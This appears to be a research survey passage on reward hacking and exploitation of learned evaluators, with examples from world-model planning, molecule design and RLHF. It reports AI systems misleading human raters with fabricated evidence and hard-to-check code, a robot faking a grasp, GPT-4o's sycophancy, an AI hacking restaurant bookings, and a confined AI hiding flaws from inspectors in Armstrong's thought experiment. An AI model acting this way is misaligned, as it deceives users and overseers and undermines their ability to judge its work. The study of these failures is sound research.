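| Adversarial rate | 52% | 16% | 7% |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 iterations, and doubling the search from 30 to 60 iterations reduced it to 28%. The predicted cost, which measures distance from the goal, kept falling. CEM found a successful plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but by the end its plans failed on 64 of those. In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the successful plan with the later failure, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

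The adversarial rate makes the damage look larger than the change in overall success does, because it counts every problem that any of the 30 plans solved. On Cube, the rate is 16%, but final success is only four percentage points below its peak.

Longer search was not always harmful. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven had adversarial rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had rates of 8% or less. MPPI, another common planner, had the highest rate, on Wall.

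To see how the search goes wrong, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidate plans from a given iteration on Wall. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so most of the predicted difference CEM used to choose between candidates was model error.

The predictions are little help in identifying which plans will fail. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame would be. The best prediction-based score separated failing plans from successful ones with an accuracy of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the adversarial rate on Wall to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range.

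The causes differ between the two tasks. In the Wall recordings, the images show the agent moving two units per unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The world model learned from both, so it predicts only half the true change in position for each action, and the planner exploits this error with oversized actions. Retraining on corrected positions reduced the adversarial rate to 5% and raised success to 82%. The Wall failures resemble specification failures because the recordings were wrong. On Cube, the adversarial plans combine ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicts, which is closer to a robustness failure.

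That account of Cube seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' finding that the scoring rule is uninformative there. Both may be right, because the 300 plans behind that finding came from the last iteration of a search. A rule can distinguish good plans from bad ones early in a search and still fail to rank the similar plans at the end.

### Reading the actions back

A planner knows which actions should produce the predicted states, so it can test whether the two fit together. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on consecutive recorded states to estimate the actions between them. During planning, their round-trip check applies this network to consecutive predicted states and compares its estimates with the planned actions. The average squared mismatch *r* is then added to the predicted cost, with a weight λ:

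$$\text{adjusted cost} = \text{predicted cost} + \lambda r$$

Suppose a good plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 0.5, while an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 4. With λ = 1, the adjusted costs are 3.5 and 5, so the planner chooses the good plan. The check works as long as the extra penalty on adversarial plans exceeds their false advantage in predicted cost, so it doesn't have to identify them one by one.

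These world models predict one state for every five actions, and different sets of five can lead to the same state. For example, a step left followed by a step right ends where it began. The check therefore compares only the sum of each set. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variation in these sums, but a network that estimated the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

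With the check, CEM's final plans succeeded on 76% of Wall problems instead of 39%, and on 79% of Cube problems instead of 64%. The adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52% to 10%. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time and required no change to the world model. Stopping CEM at its best iteration would have given a success rate of only 56% on Wall, and penalising disagreement among five world models gave 61%.

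Many systems execute part of a plan, observe the result and plan again, which lets them recover from some bad plans. With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 70% to 81% but made almost no difference on Wall, where the standard procedure already stops each search after 10 iterations.

The check brought no significant gain for planners with low adversarial rates, and several of them did worse with it, including one whose success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems before using the check. Its benefit also depends on the task. On a jointed arm, where the effects of successive torques do not simply add up, success rose only from 37% to 41%. A false prediction that happened to match its planned actions would pass the check. *CriticJEPA* (2026) also leaves the world model unchanged, but uses it mainly to judge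 proposed plans and uses search only for short corrections.

### Why imperfect world models are exploitable

In theory, even a small error in a world model can make it exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, calling two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result for rewards also holds for world models, with the same exceptions, but needs a different proof.

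The new proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the expected reward under one model and lowers it under the other, then making that change and making its reverse produce two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the models agree on every ranking. As with rewards, considering only nearly optimal policies does not help.

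A finite list of policies guarantees that a useful unexploitable reward exists, but not that a useful unexploitable world model does. The paper's counterexample is harmless, though, because every possible world model ranks its three policies in the same order.

Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. Suppose policy A gets more reward than policy B in the real environment, but B gets more in the world model. We can keep the real environment and define a second reward that also ranks B above A. For each action in each state, this reward equals the number of times B takes that action there minus the number of times A does, with later steps counting for less. B scores higher because the reward is positive for whatever B does more often and negative for whatever A does more often. The original reward still ranks A above B, so the two rewards are hackable. The second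 reward is guaranteed to reproduce the world model's mistake only for A and B, and it may rank other policies differently from the world model.

A wrong reward can mislead an agent in ways that a wrong world model cannot, because some rewards do not depend on what happens next. Suppose the true reward is one point for each press of a left button, while a proxy rewards presses of the right button instead. The two rewards rank "always press left" and "always press right" in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But under the true reward, a left press earns its point whatever the button does to the world, so no mistaken world model can reverse the true order.

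The definition counts even tiny reversals, so the paper adds a looser one. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any event at the next step. Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts reward for each step of delay. The agent's effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps if γ is 0.9. With finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, ε-exploitation is impossible if

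$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\leq\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. With δ = 0.01%, it is 101 steps. Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a model 100 times as accurate.

Because δ is a maximum, a single bad prediction can make it large. If a simulation always removes a fireball that would certainly keep flying in the real game, δ is 1. For ε = 1, the safe horizon is then two steps, however accurate the simulation is elsewhere.

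## Molecules designed to please a predictor

A chemist has to make a designed molecule before testing it, which is slow and expensive, so drug designers often search with predictions instead. They start with an assay, a laboratory test that measures, for example, how strongly a compound blocks a protein involved in a disease. They train a model to predict the assay's result from a molecule's structure. A program called a generator then searches for new molecules with the highest predictions.

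The predictor is a reward model, and the assay is its label source, so the relabelling check consists of making the molecule and running the assay. If the predictor rates a molecule as active but it is inactive in the assay, the predictor has a robustness failure. If the molecule is active but poisonous, the prediction was correct, and treating activity as the measure of a good drug was a specification failure.

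### Two classifiers that check a third

In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested whether generators exploit quirks of the particular predictor they optimise. They used public measurements for three proteins that drugs act on (EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2). For each protein, they randomly split the measured molecules into two halves with the same share of active ones, and trained three classifiers.

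| Classifier | Training data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | First half | Supplies the score that the generator maximises |
| Model control | First half, different random seed | Reveals quirks of the individual classifier |
| Data control | Second half | Reveals quirks of the training data |

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive. Its score was the share of trees that classified the molecule as active. The trees' only input was a fingerprint, a list of 1,024 yes-or-no entries recording which small groups of atoms occur in the molecule.

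Renz and colleagues ran three generators ten times each. The first mutates and recombines molecules and keeps the best. The second is a neural network that writes molecules as strings of characters and trains on its own highest-scoring output. The third moves a swarm of points through a space where each point represents a molecule.

For every protein and generator, the optimised score rose above both control scores. The gap was larger for the data control, whose score sometimes stalled or fell while the optimised score kept rising. The generated molecules also came to resemble those in the first half of the data more than those in the second. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases of the classifier and its training data. They recommended stopping a search once the control scores level off.

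The control scores are also predictions, used in place of assay results. When two classifiers disagree about a molecule, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

### How much of the gap was there before the search

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, object that Renz and colleagues assumed the three classifiers agree about ordinary molecules. To test this assumption, Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before training the classifiers. Few of these molecules had high scores, so they added close chemical variants to get ten times as many. The variants needed no assay results because the test only compares the classifiers' scores with one another.

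The classifiers already disagreed before any generator had run. For EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimised scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. For all three proteins, the average difference between the two scores reached about 0.3 among the top-scoring molecules. For EGFR and DRD2, those molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second.

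Small datasets are a likely cause. Only 40 of the 842 molecules in the EGFR data were active, so each half had about 20 active molecules for training. The DRD2 data had 59 active molecules, some of them questionable.

Selection alone can produce a gap like this, an effect called regressional Goodhart. In the earlier example with normal distributions, a candidate's value was on average half its score. If a second classifier's errors are independent of the first's, its score for that candidate is also half as high on average. The gap therefore widens as the search finds higher scores, even if the search never leaves familiar chemistry. A control score that falls during the search would need another explanation, such as extremal Goodhart.

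Langevin and colleagues used the molecules they had set aside to calculate the range of control scores to expect at each stage of the search, given the optimised scores at that stage. The actual control scores never dropped below that range. This is a lenient test, because the range covers 95% of individual molecules while the curves show averages, which vary much less, so a real decline in the average could stay inside the range. The test also doesn't cover generated molecules that score higher than any molecule set aside. The result removes the evidence that the generators exploited biases but doesn't rule this out, as Langevin and colleagues accept.

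They then repeated the experiment in two settings where the classifiers agreed from the start. For a protein called ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, they kept the data but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required every final branch of a tree to cover at least three molecules, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise single examples. They also started the generators from the molecules they had set aside. Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large chemical database, which builds a distribution shift into the search. In the new experiments, the optimised and control scores stayed close throughout.

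These experiments show that the gap isn't inevitable, but they changed the starting molecules and the classifiers together, so they don't show how much each change contributed. The pairing also made the data control less independent, because two classifiers trained on nearly identical molecules will tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement is then weak evidence that either would match the assay.

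The practical warning from the 2019 experiments still holds despite the objection. A chemist who takes the optimised score at face value will expect too many active molecules, whether the excess comes from exploitation or from picking the top scores of a noisy classifier. The remedy depends on the cause. Better data and steadier classifiers reduce the noise, while stopping early helps only if the search makes the predictions worse. Langevin and colleagues also point out that the data control used for early stopping takes up measurements that could have improved the predictor.

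### Strange molecules on which the classifiers agree

The objection doesn't apply to another 2019 finding, that many of the high-scoring molecules were chemically implausible. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, an online summary of the work by Renz and colleagues, lists reactive groups, nitrogen-fluorine bonds, and long chains of non-carbon atoms that nobody could feasibly make.

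Langevin and colleagues got similar molecules in their improved experiments. For ALDH1, the string-writing network produced molecules with many copies of the same nitrogen-rich ring, and long chains with bonds between sulphur atoms. The problem did not show up in the control scores, because all three classifiers rated these molecules about equally highly.

The shared fingerprint may explain the agreement. Each yes-or-no entry records whether a fragment is present but not how often, so a molecule can repeat a fragment with little effect on its fingerprint. Every classifier that uses the fingerprint lacks this count, regardless of its training data or random seed. Langevin and colleagues suggest studying predictors that work directly on the graph of atoms and bonds, for which a search that behaves well should also produce sensible molecules.

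A simulated assay can detect errors that the classifiers share. In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) used a neural network that returns a value for any molecule. They treated its output as the truth, much as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model. They trained predictors on a small sample of these values, optimised molecules against the predictors and looked up the true values of the molecules selected. Many of these molecules were false positives, even when the predictors did excellently on standard tests. As with the gold model, these errors can only be robustness failures. Some of them would appear in any selection of top scores, for the statistical reason above.

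### Lowering the predictions that a search would exploit

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed how the predictor is trained. Their method is for cases where designers have a fixed set of past measurements and can't make new ones during the search. At each training step, the program takes designs from the data and improves them by gradient ascent on the current predictor, just as a real search would. Training then lowers the predictions for the designs this finds and raises the predictions for designs in the data. If *S* is the prediction and *y* the measured value, training minimises

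$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}[S] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[S]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[(S-y)^2\right]$$

The second term is the usual penalty for prediction errors, and α sets the strength of the correction. To see what the correction does, suppose that the predictor could set its value for each design independently and that the search always ended at the same designs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

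$$S(x) = y(x) + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{search}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\right)$$

where the two probabilities say how often a design *x* appears among the search results and in the data. With α = 0.5, a design that the search never reaches gets a prediction 0.5 too high. A design five times as common in the search results as in the data gets one that is 2 too low. The predictor ends up wrong in both places, but the errors now steer the search back towards measured designs. For a design with no measurements at all, the formula has no lower limit. In practice, Trabucco and colleagues adjust α during training so that the average prediction for search results exceeds the average for the data by no more than a set margin.

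The final search takes 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same number as in training, so that it stays in the region where the predictions were lowered. Trabucco and colleagues prove that for a large enough α, and under assumptions about how smooth the functions are and how the network learns, the average prediction for the designs found does not exceed their average true value, though individual designs can still be overrated.

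They tested the method on seven design tasks, three of which involve biological sequences. The scores below are normalised, and each is the best true value among 128 proposed designs.

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Gradient ascent on the average of several predictors | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA that binds a regulatory protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
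| DNA that affects protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.699 |

The conservative model has no clear advantage on these tasks. On the fluorescent protein, eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, so the task hardly distinguishes between them. Scoring only the best of 128 designs also hides how many of the others failed, although laboratories often do test a batch and keep the best one. The "true" values for two of the sequence tasks come from trained networks, so the problem of shared mistakes arises again.

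The conservative model did better on designs with many adjustable numbers. On a robot controller with 5,126 parameters, it scored about 1.3 times as high as the best earlier method. It also beat the best design in the data on all seven tasks. Plain gradient ascent made a good design worse in a task that involved setting the proportions of a four-legged robot. It scored 0.293, while the best robot in the data scored 0.565.

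### From predictions to living cells

In *Designing Cell-Type-Specific Promoter Sequences Using Conservative Model-Based Optimization*, Reddy, Geng and colleagues (2024) used the method to design promoters and measured the results in a laboratory. A promoter is a short piece of DNA that controls how strongly a cell uses a gene. A gene therapy needs a promoter that is active in the diseased cells and quiet elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues worked with three related lines of leukaemia cells and scored each promoter by its activity in one line minus its average activity in the other two.

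They pretrained a network on large existing datasets, fine-tuned it with the conservative penalty on a small set of measurements from the three cell lines, and designed new promoters by gradient ascent. They used a separate group of models to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, which helped them choose a varied batch for testing. In the laboratory, the designs improved on 72% of the original sequences for the Jurkat cell line and 80% for K562. The best K562 promoter was 76% more specific than the best one in the fine-tuning data.

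Many designs passed this full relabelling check, so search against a learned predictor can find outcomes better than anything in its data. These figures compare the new promoters with the original ones, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the conservative penalty rather than from pretraining or the choice of batch.

*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search instead of changing the predictor. A design gets zero reward if its similarity to the closest molecule in the training data is below a chosen threshold. The similarity of two molecules is the number of fingerprint entries present in both divided by the number present in at least one.

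The program DyRAMO searched for EGFR inhibitors that the body breaks down slowly and that pass easily through membranes, using a separate predictor for each of the three properties. Strict similarity thresholds may leave no molecule that satisfies every predictor's threshold, while loose ones let the search stray to dissimilar molecules. DyRAMO therefore runs the search 40 times with different thresholds to find the best balance between predicted quality and similarity. It chose thresholds of 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for resistance to breakdown and 0.43 for membrane permeability. Without thresholds, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules looked nothing like known EGFR inhibitors.

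A molecule that looks unusual may still be active. Yoshizawa and colleagues checked their method against existing measurements rather than making the molecules it designed. After they removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data, the search rediscovered one of them, gefitinib. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the datasets, and the search rediscovered some that earlier experiments had found to be strong inhibitors. This check works only for molecules that somebody has already made, so it can't test new designs. The similarity rule can also fail where a small change in structure causes a large change in activity.

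### What the assay leaves out

Specification failures would remain even if the predictor matched the assay perfectly. Reddy and colleagues' promoter score compares three leukaemia cell lines, but the human body has over 400 cell types. A promoter that was active in the target line and quiet in the other two would get an excellent score even if it was also active in the liver, and repeating the assay would confirm that score.

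Simple scores can directly favour bad molecules. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein, and generators often use this estimate as part of the reward. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a perspective on generative drug design, describes how a generator can attach long, flexible carbon chains to a molecule. The chains raise the docking score because they touch more of the protein, but the molecule becomes harder to make and less able to pass through membranes.

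The relabelling check doesn't work for molecules that nobody can make, because they can't be assayed. The training data don't show the problem either, because every molecule with an assay result has been made. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) added a rough estimate of synthesis difficulty to the score used during the search, which raised the share of makeable molecules among the top 100. But the estimate is a simple formula, and a generator that optimises it can exploit its errors too.

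Adding the missing properties to the score can also make robustness failures harder to avoid. Yoshizawa and colleagues scored designs on 13 properties, including solubility, activity against eight proteins that the drug should not affect, and activity against a heart-cell channel that is dangerous to block. Each property has its own predictor and training data, and a design has to stay close to every property's training data at once. Most of the similarity thresholds that the search could meet were low, so the predictions behind the more complete score were less reliable.

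## Human raters who approve the wrong thing

Human raters can wrongly answer the question they are asked, and an optimiser that searches for their approval tends to find the outcomes they wrongly approve. A laboratory assay can also leave out properties that matter, but it usually measures the one it was built for.

### A hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences*, which announced the method of comparing video clips, describes a simulated robot meant to grasp objects. The policy learned to put the robot's hand between the camera and the object. To the raters, the hand appeared to be holding the object, because a single camera view shows little about depth.

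Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and hovering in front of the object is worth 0. If raters would give the hovering hand an 8 and the reward model also gives it an 8, the specification error is 8 and the robustness error is 0. Krakovna and colleagues also use the hand as their example of an error that comes from human feedback.

The training method nearly performed the relabelling check itself, because it kept collecting comparisons as the policy improved, so raters could judge the policy's latest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that this stopped policies from exploiting weaknesses of the reward model. It could not help with the hand, because raters would also approve new clips of the same trick. Their program also trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most. When every rater makes the same mistake, the models learn to agree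 on it, so the program is unlikely to ask about it again.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture the raters saw, which made depth easy to estimate. The method of learning from their answers could stay the same. The post gives no figures, so it is unclear how often raters were fooled.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after the model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They chose two tasks in which they could check the answers without relying on those people.

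In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right answer, and the other option was the wrong answer that got the most votes. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct if it gave the right output on every unit test. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

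Both models had 7 billion parameters. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of answers with arguments, and another on votes from ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between the two-test reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

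The final raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. For each task, they judged the outputs of the original and the trained policy on 250 problems without knowing which policy had produced each one, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

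| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved under any of the three rewards. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance on two-option questions. The last column covers only problems that both policies got wrong, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the rise.

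The raters also put at least as much effort into judging the trained policy's output. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the policy was trained. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after this training, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

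Both question-answering policies fabricated evidence, but the original policy's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The original policy also sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other, while the trained policy's arguments were more consistent. In one case, the trained policy supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

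The trained programming policy wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the policy had in effect learned to pass. One of its programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but raters easily found its mistake because the code was laid out more clearly.

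Wen and colleagues then trained policies on the true measure of correctness as a control. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seem to be responsible for the larger increase. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. In earlier work, this kind of probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it. The probe did little better than guessing on the policies that had learned to mislead raters without anyone intending it.

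The relabelling check gives different results for the three rewards. For the programs, the two tests supply both the labels and the score, with no learned predictor in between, so the robustness error is exactly zero and a wrong program that earns the reward is purely a specification failure. People who had three minutes and the passage in front of them accepted the wrong answers, so ChatbotArena's voters, who are anonymous and often spend about a minute on a comparison, probably would too.

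The remaining reward model is harder to classify because it learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit, and nobody showed the trained policy's arguments to such people. If they would have rejected the arguments, the reward model rated them higher than its own labelers would have. That would be a robustness failure, even though the arguments also fooled people in a hurry.

Wen and colleagues consider fooling people worse than fooling only a proxy for them, because people who are not fooled can still reject a bad output. They add that a developer who spot-checks the outputs may be misled in the same way as the raters. Their experiments cover two tasks and fairly small models, and do not compare raters of different ability.

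### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users reported that it congratulated someone who had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

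OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights affect the model's behaviour. The GPT‑4o update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

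An invented example shows how a change of weights can be enough.

| | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Reward with weights of 80% and 20% | Reward with weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Flattering answer | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

Each signal's rating of each answer is the same in the last two columns. The flattering answer wins once the thumbs signal has more than about 43% of the weight. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

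Pre-launch tests failed to stop the update for two reasons. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

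The A/B tests resembled a relabelling check, because the judges were users, whose ratings had also supplied the new reward signal. They approved, which points to a specification failure. A robustness failure may have added to it. Answers written during training have no thumbs ratings yet, so the signal presumably relied on predicted ratings, which may have overrated flattery even by users' standards. The A/B results are averages and can't rule this out.

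OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. The full return to the previous version started on Monday and took about a day. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to offer some users an early test phase. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Both accounts are the company's own and neither includes measurements of sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs signal.

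### How a slight preference for agreement grows

GPT-4o's sycophancy was an extreme case of a common problem. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in assistants from several companies. They also analysed existing human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimisation turns such a leaning into a habit. Let *a* be 1 if an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be the share of endorsing answers under the starting policy. For a penalty of λ per nat of KL divergence, the best policy is the one in the derivation of DPO. When the optimisation is still weak, and 1/λ is therefore close to zero, the share of endorsing answers changes at the rate

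$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[a]}{d(1/\lambda)} = \mathrm{Cov}(a, r) = p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{endorsing}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

Sycophancy starts to grow whenever answers that endorse the user's belief have a higher average reward than the others. Stronger optimisation can make a small advantage produce sycophancy in nearly every answer. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing answer in 62% of comparisons, a lead of about half a point in the Bradley-Terry model, and the answers are otherwise equal. If 30% of the starting policy's answers endorse the user's belief and the KL penalty weight λ is 0.1, the optimised policy endorses it in 98% of its answers.

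Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from a failure of reward modelling, but they assume a reward model with unlimited data, which would match the raters exactly and have no robustness error. Their result shows that specification error is enough to produce sycophancy, but the errors of real reward models may still add to it. They see the result as support for feedback from written rules or from other models, though such feedback also has errors.

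Later tests found that the problem persisted. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford, reported a sycophancy rate of 58% across versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although that figure includes cases in which pressure from the user moved the model towards a correct answer. BrokenMath presents models with plausible but false mathematical claims, and the best model tested was sycophantic in 29% of cases.

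Developers report progress in reducing sycophancy. Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. But researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2026 that features that adapt an assistant to its user can worsen sycophancy about personal matters. Progress is also hard to measure without an agreed definition. In a 2026 survey of 106 experts by Ye and colleagues, most thought sycophancy was a serious problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count.

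### Which judge counts

In each of these cases, one judge approved the outcome and a better-informed judge rejected it or probably would have.

| Outcome | Judge who approves | Judge who rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering hand | Raters with one camera view | Raters with lines that show depth |
| Wrong answer with a persuasive argument | Many readers with three minutes | Several readers without a time limit |
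| Faulty program | The two simplest tests, and many students with ten minutes | The full set of tests |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Users in the A/B tests | Some expert testers, and OpenAI after the launch |

The result of the relabelling check depends on which of these judges we treat as the source of the labels. Suppose raters with a second camera would give the hovering hand a 1 instead of an 8.

| Label source | V | L | S | Specification error | Robustness error |
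|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with one camera | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Raters with two cameras | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The total error is 8 with either judge, but changing the judge moves most of it from one column to the other. With a perfect judge, L would equal V for every outcome, so every failure would count as a robustness failure.

The two judges can be the same person. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the restaurant's bookings and replaces another guest's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives it a thumbs-up, but would object if they knew how the system got it. In another of Dragan's examples, someone with an addiction approves of answers that feed it, although on reflection they would rather quit. *Rater State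 Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in the rater's state as a further source of bias, so the same rater may judge differently at different times.

A developer can deal with this by naming the judges in advance and running the check twice. First, the people who supplied the training labels do the ordinary relabelling check. If they approve the outcome, a judge with more time, more information or better tools checks it again, and a rejection at this stage points to a specification failure. If both approve, either the outcome is good or neither can see what is wrong with it.

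### Raters as learned evaluators

A deeper objection is that a human rater is also a kind of learned model. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that human values probably share the weaknesses of machine-learning systems, which can fail on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them. He suspects that people's judgement is sensible only in a small range of situations whose limits are hard to define. Even an AI system whose goal was to find out what people want most could then end up searching for situations in which their judgement fails. It might, for example, produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

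On this view, the raters who approved the hovering hand had learned from experience what a grasp looks like, and the policy found a picture on which that learning failed. Write L* for the rating the same people would give in familiar conditions with time to think. The specification error then splits in the same way as the total error did before:

$$L - V = (L^* - V) + (L - L^*)$$

The last term is a robustness error made by the rater instead of the reward model. A critic could split the first term again by imagining an even better judge.

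People who discussed Wei Dai's argument questioned how far the comparison goes. They argued that explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. People can also notice when their intuition and their reasoning disagree. Wei Dai replied that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that this safeguard would probably not survive much stronger optimisation. Another participant asked what it would mean for human values to be mistaken, given that they are the standard. That question doesn't arise for the hand, which either holds the object or doesn't, but it is much harder to avoid for sycophancy, because the complaint is partly about what users ought to want.

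The best reason to distinguish specification failures from robustness failures is that they need different remedies. New labels stopped the known attack on KataGo, but in the case of the hovering hand, raters needed a better picture, because more labels from the same raters would have reinforced the mistake. A developer who confuses the two may therefore pay for labels that make the problem worse. How a failure is classified depends on the choice of judge, but this does little harm once the developer has specified the judge.

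This defence works only if there is a better judge than the people who gave the approval. Wen and colleagues chose tasks with known answers, and OpenAI could see how its update fared among a much larger group of users. For a plan that would reshape a whole society, there may be nobody who is clearly a better judge than the people who approved it.

### Siren worlds

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described an extreme version of this problem. In his thought experiment, people have confined a malicious superintelligent AI and allow it only to design future worlds. They inspect each design and implement the ones they approve. The AI can't lie about how to create a world, but it chooses which worlds to show. It can therefore design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering.

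The inspectors look for hidden flaws, but their methods are far simpler than a whole world, which leaves plenty of room to hide flaws from them. Armstrong counts everything they might do as part of the inspection criteria, including summaries, automated checks and clever follow-up questions. The second round of the relabelling check is then impossible, because the first already includes every available judge.

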